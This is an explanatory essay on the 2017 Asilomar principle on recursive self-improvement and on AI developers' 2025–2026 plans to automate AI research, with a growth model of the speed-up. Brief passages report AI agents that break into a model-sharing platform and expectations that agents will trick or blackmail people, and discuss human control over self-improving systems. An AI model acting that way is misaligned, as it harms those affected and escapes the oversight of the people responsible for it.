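# The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement and AI developers' plans to automate AI research

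## What the 2017 principles say and how they can be tested

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should develop artificial intelligence. Researchers, company founders and academics agreed on them in January 2017 at a conference on the Californian coast, and thousands of people have signed them since. The 22nd concerns recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems are better at making the next round of improvements. In 2017 this was mostly theoretical. Since 2024 the leading AI developers have openly aimed to hand AI research over to AI systems, which already do a growing share of it. It is therefore now a practical question whether the developers' precautions are in proportion to what they are attempting. The drafters left the principle's most important words undefined, so the text has to be interpreted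 before that question can be answered.

### The conference and the people who signed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, organised the meeting. According to Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, a two-day workshop for the institute's grant recipients came first, and a conference of two and a half days followed. One workshop panel had the title "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?", which gives a fair idea of how open the matter was. About 150 people came, by the count of IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director was among them. (Some later papers give a figure of around 1,000, which the organisers' own list of names rules out.)

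The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers collected existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, condensed the proposals into a list, and surveyed the attendees about it before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed a revised list and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

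The 90% who supported a principle could still interpret it differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with number 19, which warns against assuming upper limits on AI capabilities. But he told the institute that "this principle bothers me" because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses.

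The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now has 5,720 signatures, and people can still add their names. The signers are individuals, and their signatures don't commit their employers. GeekWire reported early on that the signers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk, who later launched his own AI company, xAI.

Other future heads of AI companies were at the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman as president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and co-founder of OpenAI, Dario Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI, and Jack Clark as its strategy and communications director. By 2023, when they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Attending the conference did not mean signing the principles,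 though, and the 90% rule allowed a principle to be adopted even if about fifteen of the 150 people present rejected it.

### Recursive self-improvement and the terms around it

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who gave talks on it in 1962 and 1963 and published the argument as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since design is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones again, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was also at Asilomar, later recast the argument as one about returns on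 reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. Growth compounds if each round of improvement leads to a larger one, but the process can fizzle out if each round yields less than the last, and Good's premises do not determine which would happen.

People have also changed their minds about what the improving "self" is. Around 2017 the usual picture was a single program editing its own code. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) describes an AI that rewrites its program so that its next version can make improvements the earlier version could not. Anthropic's June 2026 definition, as Fortune (2026) reported it, describes AI systems that design, build and train their own successors "without humans driving each step". Anthropic added that AI had not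 yet crossed that threshold. In this newer picture, the "self" is a company's whole research operation, running with fewer and fewer people, which is harder to identify than a program that edits itself.

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or other agents. AI research automation means shifting AI research and development work, such as coding, experiments and analysis, from people to AI systems. It can be partial or extend to an automated AI researcher, a system that carries out whole research projects on its own. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. A capability threshold is the level of ability that is meant to trigger stronger safeguards.

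### Reading principles 20, 21 and 22

Principle 20, headed Importance, says that advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth and that people should plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources". Principle 21, headed Risks, is firmer and says that risks, catastrophic ones in particular, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to" improve themselves recursively or copy themselves, if this "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Nearly all of the 23 principles use the word "should". Only three use "must", including principles 21 and 22, so the participants evidently chose the word deliberately.

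The words "designed to" make the principle depend on the developer's purpose. This works for a program built to rewrite itself, but much less well for a general coding model that a company sells to customers and also uses on its own training software. Nobody designed that model to improve itself, and any improvement comes from the models, staff and computers together. Whether the principle covers present systems is a separate dispute. A test of purpose also misses accidents, such as an AI developing competencies that nobody intended, which is one of the dangers Bartosch and colleagues list. The company that built a system has the best evidence of its purpose.

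In the next clause, "could lead to" sets a low bar, since rapidly increasing quality or quantity only has to be possible, not likely. "Rapidly" might set a high bar or a low one, because the principle gives no rate or baseline. AI was already improving quickly when people did all the research, so it is unclear whether "rapidly" means faster than that. "Quantity" is fairly easy to count if it means copies of a system, but "quality" has no unit. A developer could measure it by test scores, research output or how long a task the system can finish, and get a different answer each time.

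The principle does not forbid recursive self-improvement, but it requires that the systems "must be subject to" "strict safety and control measures". Training a model to be less inclined to do harm is a safety measure, while being able to shut it down or isolate it, whatever its inclinations, is a control measure. The principle requires both but lists no examples of either. It does not specify whether the measures must be in place before training, before the company's own staff start using the system, or only before the public does. It also does not specify who must impose them or who decides whether they are strict enough.

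"Commensurate" is also unclear. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who attended the conference and signed the principles, asked in an interview with the institute (Conn 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*) whether the response should match the probability of the harm, its size, or the two multiplied together. He imagined a one-in-a-hundred-million risk to everyone in the world. Someone who considered only the probability would ignore it, while someone who considered only the damage would accept almost any expense to prevent it. Multiplying the probability by eight billion people gives an expected loss of 80 lives, but including future generations can make the product arbitrarily large. Lin had this kind of problem in mind when he warned that the large numbers "might break the math". With recursive self-improvement, the probability is itself in dispute, so two developers could spend very different sums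 on precautions and both call them commensurate.

Gizmodo noted at the time that the list had no provision for enforcement or updates and did not call for government oversight, so a developer could ignore it without consequence. California's legislature has since taken up the principles in a resolution, but AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) summarises the resolution as supporting them as "guiding values", which is much weaker than a duty backed by a penalty. Lin still had some faith in norms. He said the United States had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but abided by it anyway, because the consequences of breaking so strong a norm would be too serious. But he also told the institute that if norms are the primary line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

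### The case against developers writing their own rules

Much of the scholarly criticism is about the format of the conference rather than the wording of its principles. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace that format to an earlier meeting at Asilomar. In 1974 biologists called for a voluntary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA spliced from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met there to work out how to contain the new organisms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the results into guidelines for the research it funded. Scientists tend to remember this as responsible self-regulation, but Blue and Hogan side with those who think it let the people developing a technology decide which questions the public could ask about it.

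Blue and Hogan think the 2017 meeting was worse than the 1975 one, because publicly funded researchers led the first and people with money in AI were prominent at the second. Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the 2017 sponsors. Blue and Hogan quote Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, warning in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for this approach. The biologists also stopped work before writing their rules, whereas the AI principles came six years before the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Its 2023 open letter quoted principle 20 and asked for a six-month halt in training the most powerful systems. Musk signed that too, and Fortune (2023) reported that he had launched xAI by July.

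They overstate some of their case. They name Meredith Whittaker among the critics conspicuously absent from the conference, but she is in the group photograph that Conn published. Kate Crawford, another well-known critic of the industry, sat on a panel there, and so did the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. They are still right in their main complaint that attendance was by invitation and the wider public had no hand in the agenda.

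The National Institutes of Health funded the research its guidelines covered and could withdraw that funding, but nobody has the same power over a company that spends its investors' money.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted a wide range of participants, but that the process also had to rest on the "expert knowledge" of developers, because they understood the systems' abilities and likely direction. He considered the vagueness of a phrase like "beneficial intelligence" a strength at that early stage. The developers' expertise is a reasonable justification for having them help write the rules, since people who do not understand the systems would probably have written worse ones. It is a much weaker justification for having the same developers judge whether they have followed those rules.

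Bartosch and colleagues, writing for the Federation of German Scientists, argue that the principles are full of undefined legal terms and that somebody must have the right to define them. They also observe that developers may withhold their results for commercial or political reasons, which makes legitimate outside control very difficult. By July 2026, many employees of AI companies also wanted outside help. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported on a statement in which they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Willison (2026) noted that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had been at Asilomar.

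### Four tests for a safety measure

To judge an actual precaution, one has to specify what "strict" and "commensurate" mean. The four tests below are one interpretation, and participants at Asilomar did not vote on them.

- The developer sets the measure in advance. It writes down the rule and the trigger before it has a result in hand that would make the rule inconvenient.
- The measure binds when triggered. If the developer can waive it, or rewrite it on the day, it is closer to a statement of intent.
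- Outsiders check it. They need enough access to find a failure and enough freedom to report one.
- The measure gets stronger as automation grows. A precaution that suited a coding assistant may be far too little for agents that run experiments unsupervised.

The first two tests come from "strict", since a rule that is relaxed whenever it becomes inconvenient is not strict in any ordinary sense. The last comes from "commensurate". Outside checking has the weakest basis in principle 22 itself, but principle 6 calls for AI systems to be safe "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", and without outside checking the developer is the only judge of the other three tests. All four tests concern the form of a measure. A measure could pass them all and still fail to contain anything, so its performance in practice also has to count.

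How much a developer must do also depends on how strictly one reads the principles. On a weak reading, a developer complies if it has some relevant measures, such as a safety team, a published policy and some testing before release. Every large developer could meet that standard, and the word "strict" would add nothing. On a strong reading, the work may proceed only as far as somebody has shown it to be safe. Bartosch and colleagues want something similar, with all the necessary safeguards complete well before strong AI exists, and they criticize the principles for not requiring it. The Future of Life Institute itself moved in that direction in 2025, when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support.

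Principle 22, as adopted in 2017, does not contain the words "until" or "only", and a version that did might well have fallen short of the 90% approval threshold. The most natural reading, between the two, is that developers may pursue recursive self-improvement under measures that would actually constrain them if it started to work.

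## What AI developers say they intend to build

Principle 22 covers systems "designed to" improve themselves recursively, so what a developer says it intends to build is evidence of whether the principle applies. Developers have made many statements on the subject since 2025, with very different degrees of commitment. Some are dated targets, which name a system and the month by which the company intends to have it. Others are general aims with no date. Others are forecasts or warnings, which describe where AI is heading without committing the speaker to anything, even if the speaker runs a company that is moving AI in that direction.

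The companies also mean different things by recursive self-improvement, or RSI. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve the term for AI that does the job fully autonomously. RSI in the looser sense began years ago, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next, as Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out. Nobody has yet achieved the fully autonomous kind. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. So when OpenAI wrote in mid-2026 that it saw "early signs" of RSI in current systems, a remark cited in *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), it may have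 been claiming very little. Statements about what a system will be able to do, and by when, are more informative.

### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

In June 2025 Altman was still cautious about the term. He called the progress so far a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as a system that updates its own code fully autonomously (Fortune, 2025).

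Four months later, in a livestream on 28 October, OpenAI (2025) set public deadlines for automating AI research for the first time. Pachocki said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would use significant computing power and meaningfully accelerate its human researchers. By March 2028 it wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a fully automated AI researcher. Altman described this as the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote the next day that an automated researcher had been the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI for quite a while, and that this goal helped explain why OpenAI had concentrated so heavily on coding.

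Pachocki said they might be quite wrong about the dates, and Altman said "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." There was some reasoning behind the dates, though. Pachocki measured progress by how long the tasks a model can do would take a person. He put that figure at about five hours for the models of late 2025, citing their results in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. He expected it to grow quickly as OpenAI improved its algorithms and let models use more computing power on each problem. If it did, tasks of a few days were a plausible target for the following autumn. Progress from there to an autonomous researcher is harder to extrapolate, because a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth the time.

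The targets had no precise definition. When asked about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that he preferred to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". That is sensible, but it left the definition for later.

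OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built a research intern, and defined the term in the same post, *Research acceleration* (2026). A research intern handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a well-defined task, somebody has already decided what to find out and what would count as an answer. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The human direction is considerable, since more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention by a person. The definition requires only that the system can do some tasks that would take a researcher a few days, and it does not give a success rate.

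The 2026 definition also differs from what Pachocki described in 2025. He said the interns would make OpenAI's researchers meaningfully faster, whereas the 2026 definition is about the kind of task the system can do. A system could meet that definition without making researchers meaningfully faster. OpenAI does think its agents are speeding up research, but it bases this partly on its staff's impressions and warns that overall progress will probably lag behind the figures it can measure. It also used its own measurements to show that it had reached the goal. None of this makes the announcement false, and the system it describes would have been remarkable even two years earlier. But OpenAI defined the goal on the day it declared success, so it could hardly have failed, and the same problem could arise with the March 2028 goal.

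The wording of that second goal has also changed. In 2025 the goal was a "fully automated" researcher. In September 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (the problem of getting AI to act as people intend), and so enable "iterative improvements". The newer wording is closer to principle 22, but this may be only a change of phrasing, since a system can be autonomous in its daily work and still have a supervisor.

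In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI [recursive self-improvement]" and listed building an automated researcher under the first of the company's three priorities. He wrote that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research with more attention, but does not prioritise this because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

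### Anthropic describes a trend

Anthropic has published at least as much about RSI as OpenAI, but its main statement, *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, contains no target. Its timeline of work at Anthropic begins with people writing all the code, followed by chatbots that supplied snippets, and then agents that now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "Closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves, is dated "20XX?".

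Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because research judgement does not improve with more computing power and data, or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely and include it for completeness. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people continue to choose the directions and judge the results. Favaro and Clark think the evidence currently points to this future. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on how much computing power is available. Favaro and Clark write that this outcome is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

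These are forecasts and warnings, but Anthropic is one of the few organisations whose decisions determine whether they come true. The same essay says that "we are delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", and delegating is something a company chooses to do. ABC News reported that by September Anthropic put the share of its model research and development led by Claude at 26%, though it had not expressly said how close it was to full autonomy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had been more direct about the choice, telling the Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves.

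The essay gives little support to the argument that a developer has not "designed" anything to improve itself if it never set RSI as a goal, and Anthropic does not make that argument. A company that measures its progress towards a system, publishes the measurements and keeps handing more of the work to AI has at least accepted that system as an outcome of its work.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

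Google DeepMind's leaders have made several remarks that people read as commitments, but without naming a system to build or a date. In January 2026 Hassabis told an audience at Davos that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them". Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) treated this as recursive self-improvement, but a model that learns from use does not necessarily design its successor. In May he ended the company's annual developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means a point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict or control, but Hassabis told Semafor that he meant something much milder, the era we are in.

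Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, came closer to stating an aim in August 2026. He told a summit in Berkeley that recursive self-improvement was "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis", The Next Web reported. He also admitted that current AI revenues could not justify what companies were spending on data centres and chips. If investors are counting on recursive self-improvement to make that spending profitable, developers are under financial pressure to deliver it, whether or not they have announced it as a goal.

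Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also described a trend when he wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems slowly improving themselves. Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at FAIR, one of Meta's AI laboratories, call self-improvement "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They propose that developers instead train AI to get better at doing research together with people, from the first idea to the experiment, which they think is both safer and easier to achieve. Their paper is not company policy, but it shows that developers can want faster AI research without committing to an automated researcher. Pachocki also wants people to remain involved, but OpenAI is building a system that can do the research and looking for ways to keep people involved as it does so, whereas Weston and Foerster would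 make collaboration the thing developers optimise.

Elon Musk has given the earliest date for full automation. TeamDay's *Elon Musk*, a summary of an interview at the Abundance Summit in March 2026, quotes him as saying that each model is already largely built by the one before it, and that the process might be fully automated by the end of 2026 and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. ABC News reported that he also said people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models. Musk sounded pleased about this, but his forecast for his own company's models isn't quite a target, because he did not define full automation or present it as something xAI had committed to achieve.

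### Start-ups and a Chinese roadmap

Some newer companies are devoted entirely to self-improvement. Recursive Superintelligence, led by co-founder and chief executive Richard Socher, raised $650 million in 2026 at a valuation of $4.65 billion. One of the lead investors was GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is therefore investing in recursive self-improvement by two routes. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* summarizes the thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code". The company is building systems that run experiments to improve their own capabilities, instead of relying on human engineers to design each improvement. GV describes this process as safe.

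The slogan is only half right, because people write the code to train a model, but the model itself comes from an enormous amount of computation. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", and says that meaningful advances in algorithms tend to go together with access to computing power. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said in June that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of RSI. A system that writes excellent training code still needs the training run to finish, and a start-up has far fewer chips than Google.

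The Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab in mid-2026. It had already worked with Jeff Clune, a researcher at the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind, on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Fortune described in 2025. That system starts with a coding agent, tests it on a benchmark of programming tasks, has it examine its performance logs, and evolves its code to improve its score. This is close to the self-rewriting program envisioned in 2017, and principle 22 applies most easily to that kind of system. A large company's research department is probably closer to an important result, however.

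In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) explains the roadmap's five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and chooses the remedies. At Levels 3 and 4, it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt once people are using it, and at Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers on this scale and placed 75.4% of them at the first two levels and 5.9% at the fifth. These percentages describe what the papers are about, and building a Level 5 system that keeps improving over successive generations of models remains an open problem.

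The roadmap states its authors' general aim and gives no date, and it would be a mistake to read it as the plan of ByteDance or the Chinese government. Its levels are still useful for assessing the American announcements. OpenAI's intern, which does well-defined tasks under direction, would probably be at Level 1 or slightly above. The scale measures who controls the process but not how fast it runs. Even at Level 5, people can still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto a release. A Level 1 system that carried out thousands of human-designed upgrades a day could be harder to oversee than a slow Level 5 system.

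The table gives the main statements in order of date.

| Date | Who | What they said | Kind | Condition or reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Research intern by September 2026, automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Dated target | Dates may be wrong; since September 2026, proceeding depends on human control and democratic choice |
| December 2025 | Two researchers at Meta | AI that improves at doing research with people | General aim | People stay involved throughout |
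| March 2026 | Musk, for xAI | Full automation of model improvement by the end of 2026 or 2027 | Forecast | Might take the extra year |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | AI could come to build its own successors | Forecast and warning | Would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind's strategy chief | RSI is becoming part of the case for investment | General aim at most | Current revenue does not justify the spending |
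| September 2026 | 35 Chinese researchers | Five levels leading to AI that redesigns its own improvement | General aim | People can keep a veto at every level |
| 2026 | Recursive Superintelligence | Systems that experiment to improve themselves | General aim | Improvement is to be safe |

### The reasons developers give

The simplest reason to automate AI research is that it would make advanced AI cheaper, so more people could benefit from it. OpenAI says this directly and adds that an automated researcher could also work on safety and alignment. Anthropic expects the skills involved to carry over to other sciences. These benefits are real, but they are reasons to reach the goal eventually and do little to justify reaching it by March 2028.

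Pachocki says defence is the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. He expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people along the way. AI may also help somebody engineer a pathogen. On this view, people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection, and they have little time to begin.

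This argument is serious, because people alone probably couldn't respond fast enough to an attack by thousands of capable agents. But it works only if the defending AI is aligned, and Pachocki doesn't think any company has solved that problem well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Some of the danger also comes from the developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The argument supports using the best available models to build better defences, as Pachocki also recommends, more clearly than it supports having those models drive their own development.

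Competition best explains what the companies actually do. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses on RSI because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He gives the same reason for OpenAI's decision around 2017 to seek much more computing power, when the company believed it had to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turned out. Anthropic similarly argues that if one laboratory paused alone, this would change who was in front and accomplish much less than a coordinated pause.

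But every leading developer can say this at the same time, and each could be right about its own position even if the result is one that none of them wanted. Pachocki, who works at one of these companies, comes close to admitting that they have this collective action problem. He stresses that greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the near future, is not in his view "the right collective action" for the field, and he calls racing ahead at all costs absurd.

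Marketing may also explain some of these statements. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay along with a lot of sincere belief, and the analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed rounds had gone to start-ups working on self-improvement. Others thought the companies were too optimistic. Arun Rao of UCLA expected progress to take longer than Anthropic did, because agents that answer engineers' requests are a long way from agents that manage the whole enterprise. *RSI Is the New AGI*, which collected these reactions, also called the prospect distant. Its doubts are a reason for caution when a company that wants to impress investors announces a date. They do little to help the company under principle 22, which applies according to what a system is meant to do, because a developer that tells investors it is building self-improving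 AI can't easily deny it to everyone else.

### Their reservations

After listing its reasons in its September 2026 post, OpenAI writes that they "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". The company says any decision to go ahead depends on whether it can keep people in control, and on "informed democratic choices" about what the public stands to gain and lose. It also admits that it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, discussed the announcement alongside Pachocki's hope, published the same day, that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

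The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because an automated researcher does not have to produce rapid RSI. A company could build one and then limit how many copies it ran, or have people approve every change before it went into the next model. OpenAI could in principle meet its March 2028 target and decline to go further. But unlike the target, the conditions in the post have no date, and they have no measurable threshold. The post also does not specify who would make the democratic choice, or what OpenAI would do if the public had not made one by March 2028. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it would make that judgement itself.

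OpenAI has been more specific about openness. *Quotes on OpenAI’s timelines to automated research, safety research, and safety collaborations* records a remark from the October 2025 livestream that the whole world might one day want to study RSI carefully together before entering that phase, and that OpenAI would welcome such collaboration. In December 2025 the company described RSI as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI's September 2026 post gave figures on its own use of agents and explained some of the methods behind them. The company also wants the law to require every such company to publicly track its progress towards RSI. This would at least let outsiders see how close OpenAI was to its March 2028 target, provided "automated researcher" was defined before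 OpenAI announced that it had built one.

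## How automated research could speed itself up, and whether the principle covers it

A fully automated AI researcher would have to do several different jobs, and AI has progressed much further on some than on others. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists more than sixty research tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O\*NET is a US government database of what people do in about 1,000 occupations. Its entry for computer researchers includes items as vague as "analyze problems", so Epoch AI wrote a more detailed list.

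### The research loop

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to be better at finding bugs in software. In the decide phase, somebody judges that this goal deserves scarce computing power and chooses to try a new mix of training data first. Design means choosing which small models to train, what to compare them with and what result would count as success. Build means writing the code and assembling the data. During the run phase, somebody has to watch the training, fix it when it fails and keep the chips busy. In the analysis phase, the team checks whether the improvement is real or a fluke of the test. The team then communicates the result to colleagues, who decide whether to use the new mix in the next large training run. If that run produces a better model, the laboratory uses it for the next round of research.

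People still make most of the decisions at the start and end of this process. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. But people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who similarly said that the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI running the experiments that people direct. In the bug-finding example, AI would do most of the building and running and some of the design and analysis. People would choose the question, judge the result and approve the large run.

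Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task but a person still makes the decisions. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the output. The step from 4 to 5 matters most for control, though human approval is a weaker check if agents produce more results than anyone has time to read. Epoch AI says its ratings are subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways very unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would not cover. For example, they may never need to write memos if they can share findings another way.

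There is less evidence about automating the decisions than about automating the engineering. The researchers interviewed in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* disagreed about how fast and how far automation would go, but they all focused their predictions on software engineering tasks.

### A model of the speed-up

Economists already had a growth model for studying whether the loop gets faster with each turn. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for technology in general, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues apply it to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

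Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how efficiently a laboratory's algorithms turn computing power into ability. If A doubles, the laboratory needs half as much computing power to train an equally good model. On one simple measure, the training needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling roughly every nine months.

The speed of improvement, dA/dt, depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how far the software has already come:

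dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI agents do it, better software provides more agents, or better ones, from the same chips. The simplest assumption is that L grows in proportion to A, so A can replace L in the equation:

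dA/dt = c · A^(1+d), where d = λ − β

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c · A^d. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^d, so the next doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long as the last. If d is 0.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If d is −0.3, each takes about 1.23 times as long, and progress slows. In the table, the first doubling takes twelve months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

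| Doubling | d = 0.2 | d = 0 | d = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold, and a modest difference in d determines whether that takes six years or thirty. With d at 0.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. No real process does that, so the equation must stop applying at some earlier point, and we can't use it to work out how capable AI would be by then.

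When d is negative, research slows down even if AI does it, but automation can make it slow down less. For example, if β is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, d is −0.3. Each doubling would then take 1.41 times as long as the last if the amount of labour stayed fixed, but only 1.23 times as long if AI did the research and labour grew with the software.

### Chips, people and other bottlenecks

The equation leaves out computing power, which researchers need for experiments as well as for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If a company has a fixed number of chips, many of the agents it adds will have to wait to use them. Suppose λ would be 0.7 with plenty of chips and β is 0.5, so d is 0.2. A chip shortage that cut λ to 0.2 would turn the accelerating case in the table into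 the slowing one.

Better AI earns companies more revenue, which they can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a further feedback loop and consider it "self-evidently" under way at the level of individual companies. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building chip factories and power stations.

Tasks that AI cannot do have a similar effect. If people do a fifth of the work and AI makes the other four-fifths ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI's part took no time, the job would go only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It is why the forecast depends so much on research judgement, even though judgement takes up only a small part of a researcher's day. The work may also have to happen in a certain order, so that a thousand agents cannot finish in a day what one could finish in a thousand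 days. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued that such limits could delay a technological singularity even after AI had taken over research and development (cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026).

Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. For example, if the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already reach half of the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, AI research can make them at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up while AI made such improvements and slow down again once they ran out, unless AI had also started to help with the harder parts by then.

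### What the published estimates imply

On a steady growth path, the ratio of λ to β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the ratio is above one, d is positive. The estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year for the whole process, leaving aside one of 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort as a whole tripled every year, the ratio could be anywhere between 0.8 and 2.1, so these figures don't show whether d is positive.

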